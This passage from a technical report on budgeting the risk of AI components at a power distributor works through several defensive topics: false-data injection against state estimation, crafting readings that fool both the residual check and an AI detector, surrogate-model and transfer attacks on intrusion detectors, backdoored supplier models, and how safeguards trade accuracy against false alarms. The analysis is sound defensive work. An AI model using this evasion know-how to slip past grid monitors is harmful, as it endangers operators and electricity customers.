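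The 22-fold fall in VaR depends on inputs that Camacho and colleagues took from public data and from two experts on their own team. For the terrorist group's attack, they assume that the hardening module cuts the perception system's probability of failure from 0.96 to 0.025 and lowers the chance of spread to the decision system to 0.015. With these values, only about one attack in 2,600 reaches the decision system. But in the same paper's measurements on handwritten digits, a defence reduces the failure rate only from 0.13 to 0.07. The case does not explain why the module should work so much better on a car.

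A more surprising input is the model's average of 32 denial-of-service attacks a year on a single company. This is the number of transport organisations in the whole United States that reported such an attack in 2022. Multiplying the published averages gives an expected loss of about €750,000 a year from these attacks, at least two thirds of the total expected loss without new controls. The hardening module has no effect on denial of service. Most of the fall in VaR therefore comes from the patch package and has little to do with the security of the AI.

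The same set of controls remains best across a wide range of risk aversion in the owner, but that doesn't test the figure of 32. The case is useful to an infrastructure operator only as a demonstration of the method. To use the method for the switching assistant, the distributor could treat the operator, the interlock and the relay as blocks. The simulation would then reproduce the fault tree's g of 0.05, unless the analyst also added the network diagram as a block that affects the other three.

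### False measurements and the physics of the grid

The laws of physics can also act as a safeguard. Control-room software combines many meter readings into a consistent picture of the grid, a step called state estimation, and raises an alarm if the readings contradict each other. Suppose 100 megawatts flow into a substation and leave it as 60 and 40. If an attacker changes only the first reading, to 80, the incoming and outgoing totals differ by 20 and the software raises an alarm. If the attacker changes all three, to 80, 50 and 30, the totals match and this check raises no alarm.

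In general, the readings z depend on the state of the grid x through a matrix H, plus measurement noise. The software finds the best estimate x̂ and checks that the residual z − Hx̂ is small. An attacker who adds Hc to the readings shifts the estimate by c and leaves the residual unchanged:

**(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂**

The attacker needs to know H and control enough meters. To catch such coordinated changes, operators can add a detector trained on true and false readings. This detector is an AI component that attackers can try to fool.

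*Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) describes an attack that uses a standard method from image recognition, which shifts every input slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error. As the shifts grow, the readings become inconsistent with each other, and the residual check raises an alarm before the attack fools the detector often enough to be useful. In the substation example, shifting the readings from 80, 50 and 30 to 83, 48 and 29 might deceive the detector, but it would leave a discrepancy of 6 between the meters.

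A more careful attacker starts with false readings that already pass the residual check and changes them to pass both tests, producing readings such as 83, 52 and 31. The changes must also be small enough to preserve the harm the attacker wants to cause. This is harder than fooling an image classifier, because three readings linked by one equation leave the attacker only two free choices. But if the attacker succeeds, both safeguards fail together. So if the residual check misses 5 percent of false readings and the detector misses 10 percent, an analyst cannot multiply these rates to get a combined miss rate of 0.5 percent for readings designed to pass both.

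The access an attacker needs for this is less certain. According to *HKD-ACPA* (2026), most existing methods assume that the attacker either has the detector or can query it repeatedly. The paper proposes an attack that needs only local measurements and a record of the detector's past outputs. The attacker uses this data to train an imitation of the detector, then uses the imitation to design small changes to a few readings. Limiting queries would not stop this attack, because the attacker never queries the real detector. An operator would have to protect old detector logs as carefully as the detector itself.

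These experiments mostly measure whether a model was fooled, while a risk estimate needs the physical effect or the cost. *Decision-Focused Learning for Cyber-Physical Risk-Aware Power Grid Operations* (2026) notes that researchers have paid comparatively little attention to how detection errors turn into operating costs. It proposes converting an intrusion detector's errors into a cost for each generator, which planners can account for when deciding how to run the grid.

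Two detectors with the same miss rate can lead to very different losses. Suppose a missed attack on a large generator costs $200,000 in replacement power and one on a small generator costs $10,000. Each detector misses ten attacks out of 100, so p = 0.1 for both. The first misses five attacks on large generators and five on small ones, which costs $1.05 million. The second misses only attacks on small generators, which costs $100,000, less than a tenth as much.

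### Cascades between infrastructures

A blackout also stops water pumps, traffic signals and mobile phone masts, and their failure can make it harder to restore power. Researchers usually distinguish four kinds of link between infrastructures: physical links, such as a pump's need for electricity; links through data networks; geographic links, such as cables that share a bridge; and logical links, such as prices or rules that connect two systems. Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, argue that AI adds software links that older models of interdependence don't fully capture. In one chain of failures they describe, a poisoned forecast causes a dispatch error, relays respond to the resulting overload, and several systems lose power.

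The size of a cascade can rise steeply with the strength of the links. If each failed system brings down m others on average, and m is below one, then one initial failure leads to a total of:

**1 + m + m² + … = 1 / (1 − m)**

With m = 0.5, the total is two failures. If new software links raise m to 0.8, the total rises to five. The formula ignores differences between systems, but it shows why a small change in the links can matter more than a small change in g.

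How far a failure spreads also depends on how long it lasts. If the water company near the distributor has eight hours of backup power, a six-hour blackout doesn't affect it, while a ten-hour one cuts off its customers for two hours. A safeguard that shortens blackouts by a few hours could therefore prevent most of the secondary losses. Failures often take hours to spread through physical links, which gives operators time to respond, but Thapa and colleagues warn that failures may spread between automated systems too fast for anyone to intervene.

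Protective systems can make a disturbance worse. Suppose a controller measures how far the voltage is from its target and corrects 110 percent of the error. This leaves 10 percent of the error, in the opposite direction, and repeated corrections soon remove it. If a second identical controller responds to the same measurement, the two together correct 220 percent. Each correction then reverses the error and makes it 20 percent larger. Each controller would pass a test on its own, but an attacker who knew about the pair would only need to cause a small initial error.

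Thapa and colleagues found sparse evidence for cascades caused by AI, and they describe the new links as plausible. Of the 226 sources they reviewed, 23 dealt with spread between systems, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defence. An operator can't take a value for m from this literature, but it can ask its neighbours how long their backup power lasts.

### Shared models across operators

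Companies with no physical connection can still fail together if they use the same model. Suppose 40 distributors each have a 1 percent chance a year of a blackout caused by a compromised assistant. If the compromises are independent, the expected number of blackouts is 0.4 a year, and the chance of ten or more in one year is practically zero. If all 40 use one supplier's model, and an attacker has a 1 percent chance a year of corrupting it in a way that blacks out every customer, the expected number is still 0.4, but there is now a 1 percent chance each year of 40 blackouts at once.

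Each distributor's own risk estimate would be the same in both cases. The difference matters to a national government, and to the distributors when they need help. Utilities often lend each other repair crews after a storm, which works because storms rarely hit everyone at once. With 40 simultaneous blackouts there would be no spare crews, so each blackout would last longer and cost more.

A corrupted model does not necessarily cause a failure at every distributor. If only a fifth of the distributors have weak checks on the assistant's recommendations, the same attack might cause blackouts at eight distributors. Differences in interlocks, procedures and staffing therefore reduce the shared risk even when distributors use the same model. Buying from a different supplier may help less than expected, because two products can use the same foundation model, software library or update service.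 Thapa and colleagues report that the tools for listing such dependencies are still immature. A distributor could ask its suppliers in the contract to disclose these dependencies.

### Falling back to manual operation

The last safeguard is to turn the component off and work without it, which is easier for some components than others. Operators planned switching by hand before they had the assistant and can do so again if they stay in practice. An older statistical model can replace the load forecaster, but this helps only if that model doesn't use the same false data. The anomaly detector has no manual equivalent, because nobody can read thousands of network messages a second. The distributor would have to disconnect parts of the control network instead.

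Manual work is also slower. If the distributor has 50 switching jobs a day and staff can plan 40 without the assistant, the backlog grows by ten jobs a day. That hardly matters over a weekend, but after a month 300 jobs are undone.

An incident can realistically take a month to remedy. SANS Institute (2025), a cybersecurity training organisation, surveyed more than 330 industrial security professionals and found that organisations detected nearly half of all incidents within 24 hours but needed more than a month to fully remedy almost one in five. The survey also found that 21.5 percent of organisations had an incident that year, and that 40 percent of the incidents disrupted operations.

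If the distributor could manage without its assistant for two weeks, and its incidents lasted as long as those in the survey, at least one in five would outlast the fallback. This is probably too pessimistic for a single assistant, since a company can restore a service long before it has removed every trace of an attack. But the share may be higher for an AI component that the company doesn't understand. Staff can restore a controller from a known good copy, but if an attacker has poisoned a model's training data, staff first have to find out which copies are good.

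Many organisations have not prepared to run their engineering systems in a reduced or manual way during a cyber incident. In a 2023 SANS Institute survey, 56 percent had a documented plan for doing so that they had tested in exercises. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026 by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, focuses on resilience and calls for it to become a central objective of American policy on AI security. It draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants.

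An operator should reduce g for a fallback only as far as its tests of that fallback justify. Suppose the distributor expects to prevent half of the remaining blackouts by switching off the assistant in time, which would cut g from 0.086 to 0.043. In an exercise, however, staff take 40 minutes to agree that something is wrong, while the bad switching action takes two minutes. The fallback would not prevent the first blackout, so g stays at 0.086. It could still shorten that blackout and prevent a second one, so the distributor should include this benefit in its estimate of the loss.

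## Dividing a risk budget among components

Once someone has settled how much risk is tolerable in total, an operator with several AI components has to decide how much of it each component may use. If component i causes rᵢ serious failures a year and the budget for all of them is B, the condition is:

**r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ≤ B**

Many divisions satisfy this condition, and some cost far more than others.

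The hypothetical distributor can accept 0.01 ten-hour blackouts a year from all causes. Suppose it reserves a fifth of that, 0.002 a year, for its three AI components. The estimates below are also hypothetical. They are cautious figures for λ, p and g after the distributor added a protected copy of the network diagram and extra interlock rules, which lowered the switching assistant's g to 0.01.

| Component | λ | p | g | Outages a year (r) |
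|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load forecaster | 2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Switching assistant | 4 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| Anomaly detector | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| **Total** | | | | **0.007** |

The total is three and a half times the budget.

### Equal and proportional shares

Reliability engineers have long divided targets in this way. If a machine works only when all its parts work, and each part fails at a constant rate, the machine's failure rate is the sum of its parts' failure rates. *MIL-HDBK-338B*, a 1998 US military handbook, describes several ways to divide the permitted total among the parts.

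The simplest method is to give every part the same reliability target. In the handbook's example, a radio system that needs a transmitter, a receiver and a coder must work with a probability of 0.729, so each part gets a target of 0.90 (0.9³ = 0.729). According to the handbook, this method is reasonable when engineers know nothing else about the parts, but it ignores how hard each target is to reach.

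Another method, which the company Aeronautical Radio (ARINC) developed, divides the allowed failure rate among the parts in proportion to their present failure rates. If three parts fail 0.003, 0.001 and 0.004 times an hour and the limit for the whole machine is 0.005, they get three eighths, one eighth and one half of that limit, so each part has to reduce its failure rate by the same factor.

For the distributor, that factor is 3.5. The rule penalizes a team that made its component safer last year, since the team must now make the same proportional cut from a lower starting point. The most dangerous component keeps the largest allowance. A team can also get a bigger share by overstating its present risk.

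*Assessment of Reliability Allocation Methods for Electronic Systems* (2025) describes a third rule, which accounts for the chance that the machine fails when a given part does. That chance corresponds to g, so the rule allows more frequent compromises of a component if they seldom cause an outage. For example, if the forecaster's share is 0.001 outages a year and its g is 0.01, the rule allows one compromise every ten years.

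### The least-cost division

To find the cheapest division, the operator needs to know what each reduction costs. Suppose that cutting a component's risk from its present level rᵢ₀ to rᵢ costs:

**costᵢ = kᵢ × ln(rᵢ₀ / rᵢ)**

Under this formula, every halving of the risk costs the same amount, 0.69kᵢ, however low the risk already is.

If the division is the cheapest possible, the operator can't save money by tightening one component slightly and relaxing another. A small further reduction must therefore cost the same everywhere. Differentiating the formula shows that it costs kᵢ/rᵢ per unit of risk. Setting this equal to a common value μ gives rᵢ = kᵢ/μ. The risks have to add up to B, so μ = Σk/B, and:

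**rᵢ = B × kᵢ / Σk**

A component that is expensive to protect gets a large share of the risk budget, and its present risk does not affect the size of that share. This rule holds only if no component's share exceeds its present risk. If one does, the operator leaves that component as it is and divides the rest of the budget among the others by the same rule.

Suppose the distributor estimates k at $80,000 a year for the forecaster, $20,000 for the assistant and $30,000 for the detector. Halving the forecaster's risk would then cost about $55,000 a year, compared with $14,000 for the assistant. The formula gives the forecaster 0.00123, more than its present 0.001, so the distributor leaves the forecaster's risk unchanged and splits the remaining 0.001 between the assistant and the detector in the ratio 20 to 30.

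| Division | Forecaster | Assistant | Detector | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present risk | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.002 | – |
| Equal shares | 0.00067 | 0.00067 | 0.00067 | $101,000 |
| Proportional shares | 0.00029 | 0.00114 | 0.00057 | $163,000 |
| Least cost | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.0006 | $82,000 |

Proportional shares cost twice as much as the cheapest division because they require the distributor to spend $100,000 on the forecaster, where spending reduces risk least. They would be cheapest only if k were proportional to present risk. Equal shares are cheapest when k is the same for every component and no component is already below its share.

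The handbook has a version of this rule for parts that are equally hard to improve. In its example, three parts have reliabilities of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, and the whole system must reach 0.70. Raising the two weaker parts to 0.882 each and leaving the third at 0.90 takes the least effort. The formula above gives the same answer if k is equal for all three parts and −ln(reliability) is used as the risk.

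The least-cost rule also gives teams an incentive to exaggerate the cost of improving their components, because a higher cost earns a larger allowance. An operator should ask for price quotes for specific safeguards before accepting a team's figure for k.

### What protection costs

The logarithmic cost formula also follows from the best-known model of security spending. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. In their model, an attack succeeds with probability v if the company spends nothing more, and with probability S if it spends z. They required S to fall as z rises, with each extra dollar achieving less than the one before. One of the two formulas they studied is:

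**S = v^(αz + 1)**

Here α measures how effective the spending is. Solving for z gives z = ln(v/S) / (α ln(1/v)). If the spending changes only p, this is the cost formula above with k = 1/(α ln(1/v)).

Under this formula, k rises steeply with vulnerability. With α = 0.00001, k is about $43,000 for a component that attackers compromise in one attempt out of ten and $949,000 for one they compromise in nine out of ten. Gordon and Loeb concluded that a company may do better to concentrate on moderately vulnerable assets than on the most vulnerable. In their example, with the same α and $400,000 at stake, spending pays only if v is between roughly 0.1 and 0.7.

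Under their other formula, S = v/(αz + 1)^β, the best amount to spend keeps rising with vulnerability, so it doesn't support that advice. It also changes how a budget should be divided. With β = 1, each halving of S costs twice as much as the one before, and the shares that minimize spending are proportional to √(r₀/α). If spending were equally effective for all three of the distributor's components, the assistant's share would be 0.0009 instead of 0.0004. Neither formula comes from measurements of AI components, so an operator should check whether a plan looks sensible under both.

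Gordon and Loeb also found that, for both formulas, a company should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the loss it would otherwise expect. A blackout costs the distributor $3 million and its customers $30 million. On the distributor's cost estimates, the first dollar spent on the assistant prevents $6 of the customers' expected losses but only 60 cents of its own. The first dollar spent on either of the other two components saves the distributor even less, so it would spend nothing if it counted only its own losses.

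If we count the customers' losses instead, the expected loss is 0.007 × $30 million = $210,000 a year, and 37 percent of that is about $77,000. The model would still not justify spending the $82,000 needed to meet the budget. The budget is based on a limit on people's risk of death, not on the price of electricity, so this result is not an argument against it. Gordon and Loeb also excluded public assets and catastrophic losses from the model, and did not cover a single investment that protects several assets with correlated risks.

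Gordon and Loeb later applied the model to a company with many sets of information, in *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016). For each set, the company estimates how much the next million dollars of spending would save, and keeps spending as long as the savings exceed a million. In their invented example, a set worth $100 million with a 60 percent chance of a breach gets $4 million. A set of equal value with an 80 percent chance gets less, because the first few million remove nearly all of its risk. An operator with a fixed risk budget B can use the same procedure but stop at a different point, buying whichever safeguard removes the most risk per dollar until total risk is below B.

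### Bringing the distributor within its budget

An operator can rarely buy the exact reduction a formula gives, because safeguards can't be bought in fractions. The distributor starts with the assistant, where a reduction is cheapest. It installs another interlock, which measures whether a line is earthed instead of relying on the network diagram, and blocks any command to energise an earthed line. This cuts the assistant's g from 0.01 to 0.001 and its risk from 0.004 to 0.0004. The total risk falls to 0.0034, which is still too high.

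Next the distributor adds another anomaly detector, and either detector can raise the alarm. If the added detector misses 30 percent of the intrusions that the existing one misses, the risk from undetected intrusions falls from 0.002 to 0.0006. The total is now:

**0.001 + 0.0004 + 0.0006 = 0.002**

The distributor is exactly on target, and the shares match the least-cost division. Real safeguards will rarely match both the target and the division exactly. Ten possible safeguards give only 1,024 combinations, so a computer can check them all. For longer lists, approximate methods may be good enough. *Comparison of Reliability Allocation Optimization Methods*, an early thesis, found that a method based on derivatives, like the one above, came within 0.5 percent of the true optimum.

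The handbook treats such shares as provisional. If engineers can't build a part that meets its share, they change the design and divide the target again. The distributor would have to do the same if the added detector performed worse than expected, because the plan has no margin for error.

### Detectors that miss the same intrusions

Suppose testers try 100 intrusions on each detector separately, and each misses 20. Those results don't show how many intrusions get past both.

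| | Independent misses | Some overlap | Heavy overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing detector misses | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Added detector misses | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Both miss | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| Share of the existing detector's misses that the added one also misses | 20% | 30% | 80% |
| Risk from undetected intrusions | 0.0004 | 0.0006 | 0.0016 |
| Total for the AI components | 0.0018 | 0.0020 | **0.0030** |

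With heavy overlap, the total is 0.003 and the distributor misses its target by half, even though each detector's test score is unchanged. This is a common-cause failure, like the altered network diagram, but the shared weakness is in what the two models have learned.

Models trained on similar data tend to learn the same patterns. If both detectors have learned that long connections with little traffic are harmless, an intruder who keeps the traffic low gets past both. An attack designed against one model therefore often works on another, an effect researchers call transfer.

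Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, tested whether attacks designed to fool one network intrusion detector also fool others. Alatawi used eight methods to alter malicious traffic records to fool one neural network, then tried the records on that network and fourteen other types of model. On average, the fifteen detectors classified 56 percent of the altered records as normal. For the three methods that transferred best, the median success rate across the models was 82 to 88 percent, so an 80 percent overlap is quite possible when an attacker prepares for it.

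Combining models did little by itself to prevent evasion. Alatawi built three ensembles from the nine strongest detectors, which included neural networks and several kinds of decision trees. The ensembles averaged the models' outputs, took a majority vote or trained a further model to combine them, but the altered records still evaded them 52 to 60 percent of the time. Raising an alarm whenever any one detector flags a record would make evasion harder but produce more false alarms.

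An ensemble trained on both ordinary and altered records reduced evasion to 3 percent. However, the test used the same eight attack methods as the training, and an adaptive attacker would look for a different one. Alatawi also changed the numbers that describe each connection without checking that anyone could send real traffic with those properties, so some of these attacks may be impossible on a working network.

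Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Toward Realistic Adversarial Attacks in IDS*, argue that such experiments exaggerate the danger. They say that whether an attack built against one detector also fools another depends on how similar the two are in their measurements, design and training data, and that real companies' detectors differ in all three. Their own experiment suggests that a different design alone isn't enough to stop such attacks. They built attacks against a neural network and tried them on a detector made of decision trees, trained on the same traffic dataset. By their measure the two designs were very different, but the detector missed all of the altered flooding attacks.

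Their argument is more reassuring about an outsider who has to guess what a company uses than about two detectors in the same control room. The distributor's detectors watch the same network, and their developers may well have trained them on the same public data. The distributor would get more from a detector that uses different evidence, such as one that compares breaker positions and currents with the commands operators gave. An intruder would then have to make both the network traffic and the grid's physical behaviour look normal at once.

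Language models have similar overlaps, which matters if the distributor wants a second model to check the assistant's recommendations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It offers overlapping training data as one explanation. Both studies measured ordinary errors by older models, so they don't show how often a hidden instruction that misleads one model would mislead another.

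For a risk budget, the distributor needs the share of the existing detector's misses that the added one also misses, whatever the cause. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that the amount of excess agreement depends on what one expects from independent models, since two models may fail on the same question because it is hard. This makes little difference to the budget, because an intrusion that gets past both detectors causes the same blackout whether they share a flaw or the intruder was unusually careful.

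The distributor can measure the share of the existing detector's misses that the added detector also misses only by testing both on the same intrusions. Suppose the existing detector misses 20 of 100 intrusions and the added one misses 6 of those 20. The best estimate of the share is 30 percent, but the 95 percent upper bound is about 51 percent, which would put the total at 0.0024. Even if the true share were only 20 percent, the distributor would need more than 300 test intrusions to show with 95 percent confidence that it is below 30 percent.

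### When risks do not add

The simple sum can be too high. Suppose the detector misses an intruder who alters a maintenance ticket, and the assistant then gives bad advice that causes a blackout. An analyst could count this blackout under both the detector and the assistant. If a quarter of the assistant's original 0.004 came from such cases, the true total would be 0.006 instead of 0.007. The distributor can avoid double counting by assigning each outage to the point where the attacker got in, though it should remember that a better detector would then protect the assistant too.

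The sum can also be too low, because attacks can enter several parts of a system at once, a possibility Camacho and colleagues allow for. An attacker might falsify the distributor's forecast to make tomorrow's demand look low, and mislead the assistant into recommending that a line be taken out of service the same day. Either step alone might be harmless. If attackers try this once in two years, succeed with both steps in 2 percent of attempts, and one in twenty of those successes causes a blackout, the risk is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0005 a year. That is a quarter of the budget, and someone who studied each component separately would miss it.

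Reliability engineers usually handle a shared cause by adding it to the calculation as if it were another part of the machine, according to the 2025 review. The distributor can do the same:

**component risks + shared causes + combined attacks ≤ B**

For instance, both detectors might get their updates from the same server. If an attacker has a 0.5 percent chance a year of taking over that server, and a tenth of such takeovers lead to a blackout, the budget needs an entry of 0.0005 a year for the shared cause. Someone also has to be responsible for that entry, because neither detector's team is likely to volunteer. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) likewise adds up separate budgets for data, hardware and models, but warns that adding them doesn't make them independent.

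A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst years, is easier to divide safely because the system's CVaR never exceeds the sum of its components' CVaRs. This holds only if every loss, including those from combined attacks, is counted under at least one component.

### Attackers who change targets

The least-cost division treats λ as fixed for each component, but attackers may change targets in response to the division. After the distributor installs the new interlock, an attempt on the assistant has a 0.10 × 0.001 = 0.0001 chance of causing a blackout. An attempt on the forecaster has a 0.0005 chance, five times as high. If two of the assistant's four yearly attempts move to the forecaster, the forecaster's risk doubles to 0.002 and the total rises from 0.002 to 0.0028. If all four move, the total is 0.0036. Both totals are well below the original 0.007, so the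 safeguards are still worthwhile, but the distributor exceeds its budget in either case.

If attackers always choose the weakest component, the distributor should make p × g equal for the forecaster and the assistant. These two components face six attempts a year between them, and the detectors already take up 0.0006 of the budget, so p × g can be at most 0.0014/6 ≈ 0.00023 for each. The assistant could then use a weaker interlock, but the forecaster's risk per attempt would have to fall by more than half. The whole plan would cost about $126,000 a year instead of $82,000, based on the distributor's cost estimates.

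*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker to the Gordon–Loeb model and finds that the original model underestimates the necessary spending over a wide range of vulnerabilities. In some cases, a defender should spend up to the full amount at stake. The best amount can also jump between nothing and everything, because a defence may be worthless until it is strong enough to make the attacker give up. However, the new model has only one target, so it doesn't show how attackers would move between components.

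Real attackers may not learn that the interlock exists, and many will keep to the targets they know how to attack. A reasonable compromise is to keep the cheaper plan if it would still meet the budget after a plausible share of attempts, such as a quarter, shifted to the forecaster, and to strengthen the forecaster if it wouldn't. The distributor's plan fails even that test, because one attempt a year moving to the forecaster would bring the total to 0.0024.

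Attacks also come in bursts. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, assumed that each attack temporarily raises the chance of another, as happens when someone publishes a new vulnerability. In one of their simulations, each attack triggers 0.6 further attacks on average, so the long-run rate is 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times the baseline. They found that a defender who adjusts spending as attacks arrive does considerably better than one who fixes it in advance. An operator can't build an interlock during a burst, but it can keep some money and staff time in reserve for whichever component is under attack.

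### When a supplier controls the model

So far the distributor has been able to improve any component it chose. But if it rents the assistant from a supplier, the supplier controls the training data, the model and its updates, which are most of what determines p. The distributor controls g, through its interlocks and procedures, and part of λ, through its choice of who can write to the assistant's sources. The supplier can't promise a value of r because it doesn't know how the distributor's breakers will respond to a bad recommendation.

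The distributor therefore has to hold the budget for r and translate the assistant's share into a requirement the supplier can meet. With a share of 0.0004, four attempts a year and a g of 0.001, the requirement is:

**p ≤ 0.0004 / (4 × 0.001) = 0.10**

The contract would have to specify the test conditions and who does the testing, or the supplier could meet the figure with an easy test. It should also require a new test before every update. If an update raised p to 0.30, the assistant's risk would triple to 0.0012 and the total would reach 0.0028, even though the distributor had changed nothing.

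A model can do well in testing and still contain a hidden backdoor, which Camacho and colleagues mention as a risk of outsourced models. A distributor that can't rule this out could assume that every attempt succeeds (p = 1). Its share of 0.0004 would then require a g of 0.0001, a tenth of what the new interlock achieves. This assumption may be too strict for ordinary attackers, who don't have the trigger, but it shows how much the plan relies on the supplier.

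One corrupted update could black out all forty distributors that share a model, and no single distributor's budget covers that risk. If each distributor allows its assistant 0.0004 outages a year, but a regulator would accept the joint blackout only once in 10,000 years, the limit for the shared cause would have to be 0.0001 a year, a quarter of what each distributor allows. No distributor has a reason to pay for the stricter limit, and none can see the supplier's other customers. The regulator would therefore have to hold that part of the budget and impose the limit on the supplier directly.

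## What has to be given up to meet a target

The hypothetical distributor's plan for its three AI components costs $82,000 a year, but most safeguards also have drawbacks other than their price. A model that is harder to fool may be less accurate on ordinary days, a more sensitive detector takes up more staff time, and an assistant that has to wait for approval works more slowly. Some of these drawbacks can also cause blackouts, which count against the same limit of 0.01 a year.

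### Accuracy and computing time

The usual way to harden a model is adversarial training, in which developers create inputs that fool the model and train it to answer them correctly. This often makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) cites one explanation from earlier work, that models rely on features that are useful but fragile. For example, a load-forecasting model might learn that a tiny temperature difference between two weather stations predicts a cold evening. If adversarial training teaches it to ignore differences that small, an attacker can no longer exploit them, but the model also loses useful information.

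*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened image classifiers with ordinary models, nearly all of the same or a related design. The hardened models were less accurate by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the test. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they correctly classified 73.1 percent of ordinary images and 46.7 percent of attacked images. Ordinary models scored 8.5 points higher on the ordinary images.

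Whether that is a good trade depends on how often attacks happen and how much they cost. Let q be the share of inputs that attackers alter, and let an error on an altered input cost w times as much as an ordinary error. If an ordinary model gets every altered image wrong, hardening pays when:

**q × w × 46.7 > (1 − q) × 8.5**

If all errors do equal harm, hardening is worthwhile only when attackers alter more than 15 percent of inputs. If an error under attack does 1,000 times as much harm as any other error, one altered input in 5,500 is enough to make hardening worthwhile. The distributor's forecaster makes 8,760 hourly forecasts a year and faces two attacks, or one per 4,380 forecasts, so hardening it would be marginally worthwhile if the figures for photographs applied to it.

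Hardening a model against attack doesn't always reduce its accuracy, especially if the original model had room for improvement, but the evidence from forecasting and power grids is mixed. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) hardened a model that predicts one customer's electricity use. Its average error without an attack fell from 48.2 to 46.4 kilowatts, probably because the original model fitted its training data too closely. On San Francisco road traffic, however, hardening raised the error without an attack by 5.6 percent and reduced the error under attack by only 5.4 percent. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026), software that learned to control grid voltage scored worst during training when that training included no attacks.

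A small loss of accuracy can mean many more errors. *QSTAformer* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether the voltage in a simulated grid will stay stable. The model was up to 99.9 percent accurate before adversarial training, which lowered its accuracy by at most 5 percent and left it at 95 percent or above. If the model made one prediction a minute, it would be wrong once or twice a day at 99.9 percent accuracy and 72 times a day at 95 percent.

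Randomized smoothing, which certifies an answer by running the model on many noisy copies of the input, also takes a lot of computing. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports that the standard method takes 9.8 seconds per small photograph on a data-centre processor. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, it took more than eleven minutes with a smaller model. The paper's faster method cuts these times to 0.7 and 1.4 seconds, mostly by replacing the noisy runs with an approximation, so its guarantee depends on how accurate that approximation is.

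A detector that checks a million events a day has to process about 12 a second. If each event took as long to process as a photograph, the distributor would need 114 data-centre processors for standard smoothing, or nine for the faster method.

Another way to reduce computation is to accept a weaker guarantee. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reduces the number of runs per photograph from 2,000 to 51. Its method certifies 56 percent of photographs, compared with 70 percent for standard smoothing. It may also approve, on average, up to 5 percent of inputs even though an attack has changed the answer. That limit is an average over all inputs and does not necessarily hold for any particular group, so an attacker who strikes only on the coldest evenings might find most of the mistakes there.

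### Missed attacks and false alarms

Lost accuracy is especially expensive in a detector, because nearly everything it sees is harmless. Suppose it checks a million events a day and one of them is an attack. It detects 90 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of harmless events. With b as the share of events that are attacks, d as the detection rate and f as the false-alarm rate:

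**share of alarms that are real = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)**

The detector raises about 1,000 false alarms a day and 0.9 real ones, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. In a laboratory test where half the events were attacks, 99.9 percent of the same detector's alarms would be real.

One attack a day is also far more than the distributor expects. If there were one intrusion every two years, and each detected intrusion raised one alarm, only about one alarm in 800,000 would be real. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to compare false alarms with the base rate of real ones. They warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to unnecessary shutdowns.

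Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. A risk budget helps to set the threshold. The distributor's plan gives its pair of detectors a share of 0.0006 blackouts a year. With half an intrusion a year and g = 0.02, they may miss at most 0.0006 / (0.5 × 0.02) = 6 percent of intrusions. Suppose that each alarm takes five minutes to check and the staff have time for 100 a day:

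| Threshold | False alarms a day | Hours to check them all | Missed if staff check all | Missed if staff check 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 1.7 | 20% | 20% |
| Medium | 100 | 8.3 | 10% | **10%** |
| Low | 400 | 33 | **6%** | 77% |
| Very low | 2,000 | 167 | 2% | 95% |

At the low threshold, the detectors flag enough intrusions to meet the target, but the staff would leave three quarters of the alarms unread. If they chose which alarms to read at random, they would miss 77 percent of intrusions. Reading the most suspicious alarms first would help, though it may help less against intruders who take care not to look suspicious.

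Checking all 400 alarms would take the distributor 25 more staff hours a day than the medium threshold, or about $550,000 a year at $60 an hour. The distributor could instead keep the medium threshold and reduce g from 0.02 to 0.012, for example by requiring a second person to confirm any command that disconnects a whole substation. Based on the distributor's cost estimates for the detector, this would cost about $15,000 a year and meet the same share of the budget.

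A better detector can sometimes reduce both false alarms and the harm from missed attacks. Anand and Pappas tested two ways of detecting falsified load data, each with its own hardened forecaster. The first used a neural network and raised four or five false alarms a month. Attacks that stayed below its threshold caused an average forecast error of 225 kilowatts. The second measured the gap between forecasts and readings. It raised two or three false alarms a year and kept the error under attack to 108 kilowatts. Anand and Pappas prefer the neural network because its error was smaller relative to the size of the attack. But the total error matters more to an operator, so the simpler check looks better on both counts.

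### Patching and retraining

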